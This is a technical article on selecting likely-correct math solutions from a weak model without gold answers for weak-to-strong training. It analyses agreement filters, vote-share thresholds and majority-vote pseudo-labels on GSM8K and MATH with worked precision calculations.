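# Selecting likely-correct math solutions from a weak model without an answer key

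## The problem: choosing training examples without an answer key

Language models learn to solve math problems partly by imitating worked solutions. Those solutions normally come from people or a more capable model, or they come with known answers that can be used to discard the bad ones. Label-free selection is for cases where none of this help is available. A *weak model*, the less capable of two, writes solutions to a set of problems, and many of its solutions are wrong. The task is to pick out the solutions that are probably right, using only the two models, and to train the more capable *strong model* on those solutions. Researchers care about this case because collecting correct answers takes a lot of labor and because future models may work on problems whose answers nobody can check.

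*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives a real example. Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many. How many roommates does John have? The weak model added 5 to 10 and got 15. The strong model, after some training, doubled 10 to get 20, then added 5 to get 25.

Anyone who reads the question can see that the first solution leaves out the doubling, but this is harder for a program that has to sort 7,000 such solutions. Both solutions are fluent and end in a plausible number. Their arithmetic is also correct, since 10 + 5 is 15, so a line-by-line check of the sums would pass the wrong solution. Sorting is trivial with the *gold answer* (the known correct answer, here 25), but without it the program has only indirect evidence.

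One such piece of evidence is a second model's answer. An *agreement filter* keeps a solution only if two models reach the same final answer, which Yang and colleagues call "final answer consistency". Another is the *vote share*, the fraction of many samples from the same model that end in the same final answer. A third is a confidence score, computed from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own output. A question with a solution that passes a filter based on one of these signals is a *likely-correct sample* ("potentially positive" in Yang and colleagues' wording). Its answer is then a *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. All of these signals are open to *shared error*, as when two models both tend to skip the word "twice" and so agree on the wrong answer, 15.

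### Why the teacher is a weak model

The experimental setup comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper first circulated in 2023. The team was worried about human supervision. Developers steer current models by rewarding behavior that human raters like, which works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad, but they can't if a model produces a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could run experiments on superhuman models, so the team used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large model to stand in for the superhuman one.

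The procedure has three steps. First, fine-tune the small model on gold labels; its test accuracy is the *weak floor*. Second, let the small model label examples that it has not trained on, and fine-tune the large model on those labels. Third, fine-tune the large model on gold labels instead, which gives the *strong ceiling*. The second model usually lands somewhere between the other two, and the *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures where:

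$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak floor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak floor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means that weak labels did as well as gold labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student did only as well as its teacher, and a negative value means it did worse.

Training rewards the student for copying the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the teacher. The hope is that the student, a larger model, already learned most of the skill from its original training on text, and the weak labels only have to bring it out. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language classification tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. They usually recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

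None of those tasks needed a written argument. A label was a yes or no, a preference, or the first move of a chess puzzle. In math, the training material is a *reasoning chain*, the written steps of a solution, followed by a final answer, and the student gets all of it through *supervised fine-tuning*: it learns to reproduce given solutions token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower

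$$-\sum_t \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

over every solution in the set. Nothing in that sum depends on whether the solution is right. The roommates solution that ends in 15 pulls on the parameters in the same way as the one that ends in 25, which is the reason for sorting before training.

The strong model can also produce its own solutions by *in-context learning*, where it reads a few worked examples in the prompt before answering and its parameters don't change. Yang and colleagues use four randomly chosen solutions from the weak model as the examples, any of which may be wrong. Llama2-70b, their strong model, solved 18.35% of grade-school test problems with no examples and 56.48% with four examples from Gemma-2b, a weak model that itself solves 25.17%. Four possibly wrong examples can't have taught the model much arithmetic, so it probably had most of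 the ability already.

### The two datasets, and one gap worked by hand

Those grade-school problems come from GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The harder dataset, MATH, comes from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. Each final answer is in a marked box in a standard format, so a program can compare a model's answer with the gold answer.

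Take Llama2-7b as the weak model on GSM8K. It scores 33.81%, which is the floor. Llama2-70b, after fine-tuning on all 7,000 of its solutions, good and bad, scores 42.38%. The ceiling is about 71.95%. So

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{42.38 - 33.81}{71.95 - 33.81} = \frac{8.57}{38.14} \approx 0.22$$

and more than three quarters of the gap is still open. (The ceiling here is worked back from the 22.47% that Yang and colleagues print, so the sum illustrates the formula and does not check their result.)

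PGR becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. For Gemma-2b on MATH, the printed numbers imply a floor of 11.6% and a ceiling of 17.8%. That 6.2-point gap is only 31 problems on the 500-problem test, so each problem moves PGR by about 3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues see little meaning in how PGR varies between weak models, and they report plain test accuracy in their main results.

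Both datasets are now saturated for frontier models, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines as scores so high that a test can no longer distinguish between models. Models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH at its launch, but OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on it by December 2024, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier models had reached about 95% on GSM8K by early 2025 and that some developers had stopped reporting it.

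Grading a filter requires problems that the weak model often gets wrong, and answers that researchers can hide during selection and use afterwards to count the mistakes. GSM8K and MATH still meet both requirements for small models. They are less useful for measuring the effect of training on the filtered set, at least with newer strong models. In Yang and colleagues' preliminary tests, Llama3-70b reached most of its potential on both datasets through in-context learning alone, and fine-tuning added little or did harm.

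The gold answers also contain errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues took a sample of 300 questions and inspected each one that at least one frontier model got wrong. They threw out 26 as badly posed and corrected the answer to one more. They report errors in 5% of GSM8K, although 26 in 300 is nearer 9%. Stanford HAI gives GSM8K an invalid-question rate of 42%, but its chart plots Precision@50. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines Precision@k as the share of the k most suspicious questions that experts confirm are bad. The 42% therefore means that 21 of the 50 most suspicious questions were bad, which is little evidence about the other thousand or so test questions. An error rate of a few percent is tolerable for judging a filter, though it makes a filter that is right 97% of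 the time hard to tell from one that is right 99% of the time.

### Precision and yield

Two numbers describe a filter. *Precision* is the fraction of selected samples whose final answer is in fact correct. *Yield* is the fraction of all questions that survive selection. Suppose the weak model has written one solution to each of 100 questions, 40 of them correct, and some signal ranks the solutions from most to least trustworthy:

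| Rule | Kept | Correct among kept | Precision | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| Loose threshold | 50 | 35 | 70% | 50% |
| Strict threshold | 20 | 18 | 90% | 20% |

Going from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 30 solutions, of which 17 (57%) are correct, and this lowers the overall accuracy from 90% to 70%. The same thing happens with any signal that ranks well, because it puts the solutions most likely to be correct first, so each further batch is less accurate than the ones before it.

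There is also a hard limit that has nothing to do with the quality of the signal. Precision times yield equals the number of correct solutions kept, divided by the number of questions. That can't exceed the weak model's accuracy $a$, and so

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{a}{\text{yield}}.$$

With 40 correct solutions in the pool, a rule that keeps 50 has a precision of at most 80%, even with perfect ranking. A stricter threshold can lower both precision and yield, instead of trading yield for precision, if the top of the ranking is full of solutions with shared errors. The threshold then keeps those solutions and discards correct ones ranked lower.

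On hard problems, a weak model produces few correct solutions to select from. Gemma-2b got 644 of 6,000 MATH training questions right, about 11%. Yang and colleagues' agreement filter kept 448 of the 6,000 (7.5%). They found this too little to train on, so for their main results they brought the set up to 1,000 by adding randomly chosen samples on which the two models disagreed.

Precision depends only on final answers, so a chain that reaches the right number through faulty steps still counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues observed such chains in their data.

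### What "without ground truth or external verifiers" rules out

Selection cannot use gold answers to the questions in the pool, or anything built from gold answers to the same kind of question. Cobbe and colleagues trained a *verifier*, a model that scores solutions, by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem and marking each one by whether it reached the known answer. The finished verifier can score a new solution without a gold answer, but training it required several thousand of them. Reward models trained on gold answers are excluded for the same reason.

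A stronger model may not act as judge or teacher, since learning from a stronger model is distillation and presupposes that one exists. Running code to test a solution is out too, and so are proof checkers, programs that mechanically verify each step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean. In both cases the verdict comes from outside the two models. What remains is the questions, the weak and the strong model, as many samples from each as the budget allows, and the probabilities they assign. (A correctness predictor trained on labels from other datasets is a borderline case.)

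*STaR* (2022) uses a similar procedure but relies on known answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues have a model write reasoning chains for a set of problems, keep the chains whose final answer matches the known one, fine-tune the original model on those, and repeat with the improved model. When the model fails, they add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, ask for a chain that leads to it, and delete the hint before training. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline.

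Let $\hat a_i$ be the model's answer to question $i$ and $a_i^*$ the gold answer. STaR keeps a chain when $\hat a_i = a_i^*$, while an agreement filter keeps it when $\hat a_i = b_i$, where $b_i$ is another model's answer. STaR's precision is 100% by construction, apart from mistakes in the gold answers, but the agreement filter's precision depends on how often matching answers are correct. STaR's hint has no label-free counterpart. Zelikman and colleagues correctly describe STaR as working without a check on the new chains, but it needs a gold answer for every question.

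Most label-free experiments still use gold answers, most heavily in training the weak model. Yang and colleagues split the training data in half and fine-tune the weak model on one half with gold solutions, using 7,000 problems for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH. The strong model gets only the questions from the other half. (GSM8K has just 7,473 training problems, so they added similar data from another project to both halves.) Burns and colleagues make most of their weak supervisors the same way. This is a reasonable analogy for human supervision, since human supervisors also learned from somewhere. But someone with only unanswered problems and an off-the-shelf small model would start from a worse position than these researchers did. In one experiment, on a harder dataset called OlympicArena, Yang and colleagues skip the fine-tuning on gold solutions and use an unmodified Llama3-8b-instruct as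 the weak model.

Smaller amounts of information from the answer key can come in when researchers choose settings. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that they compared results with the ground truth while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout. Yang and colleagues searched over several training settings, list no validation set, and do not say which data decided the choice. They also say they ran only one round of selection on MATH because the selected data had low accuracy, which they could know only from gold answers. A choice between two values of a training setting seems unlikely to produce a ten-point gain on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, but it might on the 500 MATH test problems, where one point is five problems.

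## Agreement between the weak and the strong model

An agreement filter needs two attempts at every question. Yang and colleagues take one from each model. On GSM8K their procedure has three steps:

1. The weak model, after its fine-tuning on other questions, writes one reasoning chain and one final answer for each of the 7,000 questions in the pool.
2. The strong model solves the same questions by in-context learning, with four randomly drawn, unchecked weak solutions as its examples.
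3. A program keeps a question if the two final answers match, and drops it otherwise.

If the two models answer 15 and 25 to the roommates question, it drops out.

Each kept question has two chains, one from each model, that end in the same number. The training set can use the weak model's chains, the strong model's chains, or both. All three options have the same precision because they share the same final answers, but the steps in between can differ in quality. The agreement rule has no threshold to adjust, so a user who wants higher precision at a lower yield has to add something, such as a third model or more samples.

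### Why a match suggests a correct answer

Yang and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that when two models with "distinct data representations" reach the same answer to an open-ended question, the answer is more likely to be right. That seems correct, but it depends on three premises.

Agreement between the weak and the strong model can identify correct solutions only if both models are sometimes right. If the weak model never solved a problem, every match would be on a wrong answer.

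Another is that wrong answers scatter over many values. The roommates question has one right answer, 25, and a lot of wrong ones: 15 for a solver who skips the doubling, 20 for one who forgets the extra five, 30 for one who adds first and doubles afterwards. Two right solutions always match, while two wrong ones match only if they happen to land on the same value. Write $q_w(v)$ for the probability that the weak model's answer is $v$, given that it is wrong, and $q_s(v)$ for the same probability for the strong model. If the two models pick their wrong answers separately, the chance that two wrong answers coincide is

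$$c = \sum_{v} q_w(v)\, q_s(v).$$

If all $k$ possible wrong values were equally likely, $c$ would be $1/k$. In practice, common slips produce some wrong values far more often than others, so $c$ is much larger than $1/k$.

Yes/no questions are the worst case because they have only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers must match and $c = 1$. Suppose that one model is right on 60% of yes/no questions and another on 70%, independently. They are both right 42% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 42/54 = 78% of the time. On open-ended questions with the same accuracies and $c = 0.06$, they would be right 98% of the time when they agree.

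The remaining premise is that the models err independently, meaning that the strong model is equally likely to get a question right whether or not the weak model does. This is false to some degree. A long or confusing question is harder for both models, and the strong model has also just read four of the weak model's solutions. Many models also make some of the same mistakes, for reasons that no filter of this kind can detect.

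The two sets of answers are even less independent in the second round that Yang and colleagues run on GSM8K. They fine-tune one copy of the strong model on the weak model's chains and another on the strong model's chains, have both copies solve all the questions again, and keep the questions where their answers match. Both copies started as the same Llama2-70b and learned the same final answers to the same questions, including the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues argue that the copies still differ enough because their training data came from different sources. They report precision only for the first round.

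### The precision formula

Let $p_w$ and $p_s$ be the accuracies of the weak and the strong model. Under independence, a question falls into one of three cases:

- Both models are right, with probability $p_w p_s$. Their answers match.
- Exactly one model is right. Their answers can't match.
- Both models are wrong, with probability $(1-p_w)(1-p_s)$. Their answers match with probability $c$.

The yield is the total probability of a match, and precision is the share of it that comes from the first case:

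$$\text{precision} = \frac{p_w p_s}{p_w p_s + (1-p_w)(1-p_s)\,c}.$$

Take Gemma-2b as the weak model on GSM8K. It has $p_w = 0.25$, and Llama2-70b with four of its solutions in the prompt has $p_s = 0.56$. The models are then both right on 14% of questions and both wrong on 33%. If two wrong answers never coincided, precision would be 100%, and if they always did, it would be 30%. Yang and colleagues measured 0.88. Solving for $c$ gives

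$$c = \frac{0.14 \times 0.12}{0.88 \times 0.33} \approx 0.06,$$

the same as if each model picked its wrong answers from about 17 equally likely values.

The two accuracies in this calculation come from the test set, but the filter ran on training questions. On MATH, Gemma-2b got 11.6% of the test set and 10.7% of the pool right, while Mistral-7b got 13.6% and 14.4% right. Using test accuracies therefore looks harmless on MATH, but this is less certain on GSM8K, where nearly half of the pool is data added from another project.

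A bigger caveat is that $c$ is the value that makes the formula fit, not a measured quantity, so it reflects every way the two models depend on each other.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s} \times \frac{p_w}{(1-p_w)\,c}.$$

The first factor is the odds that the strong model is right, before anyone looks at the weak model's answer. The second is how much a match multiplies those odds. This factor exceeds 1 whenever $p_w/(1-p_w)$ is greater than $c$, so with $c = 0.06$, a match raises the odds even if the weak model is right only 6% of the time. This is why a model that solves a quarter of the problems can help confirm the answers of one that solves more than half.

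### Measured precision

Yang and colleagues checked the selected questions against the hidden gold answers. The table shows their results beside the test accuracies from their main chart. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Weak model | $p_w$ | $p_s$ | Measured precision | Implied $c$ | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 59.1% | 89.8% | 0.08 | 6.1 |
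| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 56.5% | 88.0% | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.6% | 92.4% | 0.19 | 7.6 |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 4.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 0.007 | 6.6 |

On GSM8K, between 25% and 60% of the weak model's solutions are correct before filtering, and about 90% of those the filter keeps are correct. This precision hardly depends on the weak model. Mistral-7b is more than twice as accurate as Gemma-2b, but the precision of its filtered solutions is only four percentage points higher.

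On MATH, more than half of the selected answers are wrong. The last column suggests that a match is still informative on harder problems, since it multiplies the odds that the strong model is right by 6.6 on MATH, about as much as on GSM8K. But the starting odds are much lower on MATH. Llama2-70b is right on 59% of GSM8K questions before any filtering but only 11% of MATH questions, and multiplying such low odds by six or seven leaves them near even. In terms of the formula, both models are wrong on about 85% of MATH questions and both right on about 0.5%, so even if wrong answers coincide less than 1% of the time, they can produce as many matches as right answers do. If $c$ were 0.06 on MATH, as it was for Gemma-2b on GSM8K, precision would be about 9%.

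Yang and colleagues also print MATH figures of about 30% for Gemma-2b and 25% for Mistral-7b. These figures include the randomly added mismatches, so they don't measure the filter, but its own precision can be recovered approximately. Gemma-2b's set of 1,000, made up of 448 matches and 552 added questions, contains 304 correct weak solutions. Gemma-2b solved 644 of the 6,000 questions in total, so if $x$ of its correct solutions are among the matches, the other $644 - x$ lie among the 5,552 mismatches, and a random draw of 552 should catch about a tenth of them:

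$$x + \frac{552}{5552}(644 - x) = 304 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 266.$$

That is a precision of about 60%. The same calculation for Mistral-7b gives about 63%. The filter is therefore more precise with these two weak models than with Llama2-7b, as expected from their higher accuracy, but still far less precise than on GSM8K.

### What the fitted value of c conceals

On MATH, Gemma-2b is right on 644 questions and the strong model is right on about 12.6% of all questions. If their correct answers were independent, both would be right on about 81 questions. The estimate above is 266, more than three times as many, probably because the same questions are easy for both models.

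Call the extra probability of both being right $v$. The two accuracies are fixed, so the probability of both being wrong must rise by the same $v$, and precision becomes

$$\frac{p_w p_s + v}{p_w p_s + v + \big((1-p_w)(1-p_s) + v\big)\,c'},$$

where $c'$ is now the true rate at which answers coincide when both models are wrong. Perhaps surprisingly, dependence of this kind can help the filter. Adding $v$ to both terms helps the smaller one more in proportion, so for a given $c'$ it raises precision whenever $p_w + p_s < 1$. This is the usual situation with hard problems. For Gemma-2b on MATH, 182 wrong matches among roughly 4,870 questions that both models missed give a $c'$ of about 0.037, whereas the simple formula returns 0.012. The wrong answers coincide three times as often as the simple formula suggests, and shared difficulty hides most of the damage.

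The correction works in the other direction for Mistral-7b on GSM8K, where the accuracies add up to more than 1, and this may explain part of its high $c$. If the two models' successes had a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative value), the true rates on GSM8K would be about 0.07 for Gemma-2b, 0.09 for Llama2-7b and 0.16 for Mistral-7b, a narrower spread than in the table. Faulty gold answers could account for some of what remains of Mistral-7b's high rate. When the answer key is wrong and both models are right, the comparison counts their answers as matching wrong answers. With an error rate of a few percent in GSM8K, such cases could make up a good part of the 7.6% of Mistral-7b's matches that count as wrong.

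### Tests with newer models

Two papers from 2026 measure answer agreement on math with newer models, although neither uses it to select training data for a stronger model.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3, Gemma-3, Mistral and OLMo-3 families. Two models answer the same question, and a mismatch counts as a warning that the first model's answer is wrong. They scored this signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Answer agreement had an average AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K, the highest of the signals they compared there, and 0.756 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

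This fits the premise that agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when wrong answers can vary more, but the comparison is weak support for it. A match is a yes/no signal, so its AUROC is the average of two rates: how often the models agree when the first is right, and how often they disagree when it is wrong. Under the premises above, those rates are $p_s$ and $1 - (1-p_s)c$, where $p_s$ is the checker's accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the checkers, is right on 72% of MMLU questions. At that accuracy, raising $c$ from 0.06 to the one in three expected from four answer options lowers AUROC by only about 0.04, while Gorbett and Jana found a drop of 0.14. The checker's accuracy has a larger effect (Qwen2.5-7B gets 90% on GSM8K), and wrong options that many models choose may too.

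Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of four much larger models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solves each problem once, and the most common answer wins. The most relevant result for an agreement filter is how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. They did so on 1.4% of GSM8K questions, 0.4% of the 500 MATH test problems and 4.0% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The GSM8K rate is about 18 questions, some of which may have errors in the answer key. Two models would agree on a wrong answer more often than all four do, so these rates are a lower bound for a two-model filter.

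Liu also derives a formula that handles shared difficulty explicitly. Each problem has its own chance of being solved, which varies around the models' mean accuracy $a$, and $\rho$ is the resulting correlation between the models' errors. A model that is wrong lands on one popular wrong answer with probability $s$, and otherwise on a wrong answer that no other model gives. For two models, the probability of a wrong match is then

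$$s^2\left[(1-a)^2 + \rho\, a(1-a)\right].$$

Here $s^2$ corresponds to $c'$ and $\rho\,a(1-a)$ to $v$. Liu's predictions of how often the whole panel gives the same wrong answer were off by 0.009 on average over seven benchmarks, though on OlympiadBench the formula gave 2.2% and the actual rate was 4.0%. Liu calls the formula parameter-free because he doesn't tune $a$, $\rho$ and $s$ to fit the result, but he needs gold answers to measure them.

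The highest rate of unanimous wrong answers was 14.3%, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. Liu attributes this to the limited number of options, which forces wrong answers to coincide. Something else must also lead the models to the same wrong options on MMLU-Pro, because the rate was only 3.0% on GPQA, a science test with four options, even though the panel was less accurate there.

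### Co-training and accuracy estimates without labels

The idea of using two imperfect predictors to confirm each other's answers is much older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify university web pages from a handful of labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Each page came with two kinds of information, or *views*: the words on the page and the words in links to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page, given enough labels.

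Co-training starts with a weak predictor for each view. A link that contains "my advisor", for instance, probably points to a faculty member's page. The program treats the pages behind such links as "probably positive" examples and uses them to train the classifier that reads the page text. That classifier then finds new examples for the one that reads links, and the process repeats.

Blum and Mitchell proved that co-training can raise any predictor that is slightly better than chance to arbitrarily high accuracy using only unlabeled data, if the two views are independent given the true label and the classifier can learn from examples with randomly flipped labels. Independence is essential because it makes one view's mistakes look like random noise from the other view. A learner can average out random noise, but if the mistakes follow a pattern visible in its own view, it will learn the pattern.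 Blum and Mitchell thought independence was somewhat plausible for web pages, since the person who writes a page usually doesn't write the links to it. They added that their theorem could be read as a reason to doubt the independence assumption, because so much follows from it.

There is less reason to treat the two models in the agreement filter as independent than the predictors in co-training, because both models read the same text rather than different views of the problem. They differ in size, original training data and recent fine-tuning, which might lead them to make different mistakes, but they are equally exposed to a misleading question. In co-training, one predictor also labels examples for the other, even if the other has no prediction yet, whereas the agreement filter requires both models to have answered.

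A related line of research uses agreement to estimate how accurate classifiers are when nobody has the labels. The simplest version works for three yes/no classifiers with independent errors. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of classifier $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ the fraction of cases on which classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $\alpha_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$, which rearranges to

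$$2\alpha_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three classifiers give three such equations in three unknowns. If the three pairs agree on 62%, 56% and 54% of cases, the only solution in which all three classifiers beat chance is accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same kind of product structure for larger sets of yes/no classifiers. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, such as that an item can't belong to two exclusive categories, and its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets. Epidemiologists face the same problem when no definitive medical test exists, and *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies their solution, the Hui-Walter method, which compares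 results across several populations.

The agreement rate between two models can estimate their accuracy well even when agreement is a poor filter for correct answers. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four items and two classifiers. Each classifier is right on two items, and they agree on two, so the agreement rate and the accuracy are both 50%. But they are both right on only one of the items they agree on, and both wrong on the other. Keeping only those two items would give a precision of 50%, the same as keeping all four.

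With only a weak and a strong model, even the estimate is out of reach. The one thing a user can observe is how often the answers match, and that gives a single equation,

$$\text{yield} = p_w p_s + (1-p_w)(1-p_s)\,c,$$

with three unknowns. The filter therefore can't reveal its own precision. On OlympicArena, where the training questions came without answers, Yang and colleagues kept 746 of 6,020 questions, or 12.4%, and could not check how many were right. But precision can't exceed accuracy divided by yield, which holds for the strong model's accuracy as well as the weak model's, and the strong model was right on just 8.6% of test questions. If that rate also holds for the training questions, precision was at most 8.6/12.4, or about 70%, and at least 220 or so of the 746 pseudo-labels were wrong.

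## Agreement among repeated samples from one model

Repeated samples from one model can take the place of a second model. A language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes, so ten attempts at the roommates question can give different answers. If six end in 25, three in 15 and one in 20, the vote share of 25 is 60%.

Researchers first used such votes to answer questions. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues described a method called *self-consistency*, which samples several reasoning chains and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the steps leading to it. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues used the same votes to make training data without gold answers. They fine-tuned a model on the chains it had generated that ended in the most common answer.

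### The vote-share rule

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, apply the idea to a weak and a strong model. They take the same pools of 7,000 GSM8K and 6,000 MATH questions as Yang and colleagues. Their weak models are Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, which they use as released, without fine-tuning on gold solutions. The rule has three steps:

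1. The weak model writes ten solutions to each question at temperature 0.6.
2. A program counts the final answers and takes the most common one.
3. The program keeps the question if the vote share of this winning answer reaches a threshold, and the answer becomes the pseudo-label.

This method does not use the strong model. It requires more samples than the agreement filter (70,000 solutions for the GSM8K pool instead of 14,000), but it gives the user a threshold to adjust. Precision still cannot exceed accuracy divided by yield, though accuracy here means the accuracy of the winning answers, which can be higher than that of single solutions.

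Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, the model draws each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the token's original probability. Values below 1 favor tokens that were already likely, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Ten samples at temperature 0 would be identical, so every question would have a vote share of 100%. A vote-share threshold that suits one temperature may therefore be too loose or too strict at another.

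### What a vote estimates

Let $\pi(v)$ be the probability that one sampled solution ends in the answer $v$. Because the samples are independent, the vote share of $v$ approaches $\pi(v)$ as more are drawn, and the winner is almost always the answer with the highest $\pi$. This answer, the model's most common one, may or may not be correct.

Suppose the weak model ends in the correct answer, 25, with probability 0.3 and in 15 with probability 0.5, while the remaining 0.2 scatters over many values. In ten samples, an answer with probability $p$ gets at least six votes with probability

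$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

This is 0.38 for 15 and 0.05 for 25. If a 60% threshold accepts an answer to this question, the odds are about 8 to 1 that it is the wrong one. A stricter threshold makes the odds worse. All ten samples end in 15 with probability $0.5^{10}$ and in 25 with probability $0.3^{10}$, so the odds against the correct answer are

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 165 \text{ to } 1.$$

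A unanimous vote on this question is rare, about one in a thousand, but it is nearly always wrong.

Without a threshold, extra samples make the vote less accurate here. A single solution is right 30% of the time, but the correct answer wins outright only about 18% of the time in a vote among ten samples and about 1% of the time among a hundred.

With a threshold, extra samples can help even when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the threshold is 60% and the model gives the wrong answer 15 with probability 0.5, then 15 reaches the required 60 votes out of a hundred only 3% of the time, so the filter almost always drops the question. If 15 had a probability of 0.7, above the threshold, its chance of passing would rise from 85% with ten samples to 99% with a hundred. With enough samples, the filter keeps exactly the questions whose most likely answer has a probability above the threshold,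 and its only remaining mistakes are wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

### Why precision can still rise with the threshold

A real pool mixes questions of different difficulty. Take one in which half of the questions are like the example above, and the other half are easy, with a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer and scattered wrong answers. With ten samples per question, the results are:

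| Votes required | Yield | Precision, whole pool | Precision, hard half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 71% | 74% | 11% |
| 8 | 49% | 94% | 3% |
| 10 | 17% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The stricter threshold raises precision on the whole pool even though precision falls on the hard half, because it removes hard questions much faster than easy ones. At ten votes, almost all the remaining questions are easy. The stricter threshold therefore helps find questions the model can solve, but it doesn't help find the right answers to those it can't.

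The rise in precision depends on how many questions have a wrong answer that the model gives almost every time. Suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.98 on a tenth of the questions, and the other two kinds of question make up equal shares of the rest. Precision is then 64% at six votes, 77% at eight and 66% at ten. It falls after eight because requiring ten votes removes more than 60% of the easy questions the filter had kept, but only about 18% of the consistently wrong ones.

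Shi and colleagues plot label accuracy against the threshold, and it rises consistently, so questions of this last kind were apparently not common enough in their data to reverse the trend. (The strong model nevertheless learned less from the strictest selections, which had lost too many hard questions.)

### Sampling error and wrong favorites

A vote can fail because the model's most likely answer happened not to be the most common one in the samples, or because that most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two causes mathematically. The training method they study samples many solutions to an unlabeled problem from a model and treats the most common answer as correct. It then trains the model to make solutions with that answer more likely and other solutions less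 likely, and repeats the process.

Their proof assumes that each question has only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one sample is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the winner of $m$ samples differs from the favorite answer. Then

$$\text{error rate of the vote} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \rho > 1/2 \\ 1 - V & \text{if } \rho < 1/2, \end{cases} \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

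With 32 samples and $\rho = 0.7$, $V$ is at most 8%, so the vote is wrong at most 8% of the time. With $\rho = 0.3$, it is wrong at least 92% of the time. Sampling error helps in the second case, because the vote can be right only when the samples are unrepresentative of the model.

As the number of samples $m$ grows, the average error rate over many questions approaches the fraction of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. The gap shrinks exponentially in $m$, provided that no question has a $\rho$ too close to one half, so fairly soon there is little sampling error left for more samples to remove. When Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples on competition problems, more samples did make the pseudo-labels steadier.

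Math questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can be the favorite without having a probability above one half, as long as each wrong answer is less likely. When the favorite is wrong, a sample that differs from it may be another wrong answer, so the error rate is at least $1-V$ instead of exactly $1-V$. Taking more samples still removes $V$ but doesn't correct wrong favorites.

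Wang and colleagues say that when a model's most common answer is wrong, the error is generally impossible to identify without external supervision. This is true when only the samples are available, since an answer can get 90 out of 100 votes whether it is right or wrong. More samples from the same model can't supply the missing information, but a second model can supply part of it, because its most common answer may be different.

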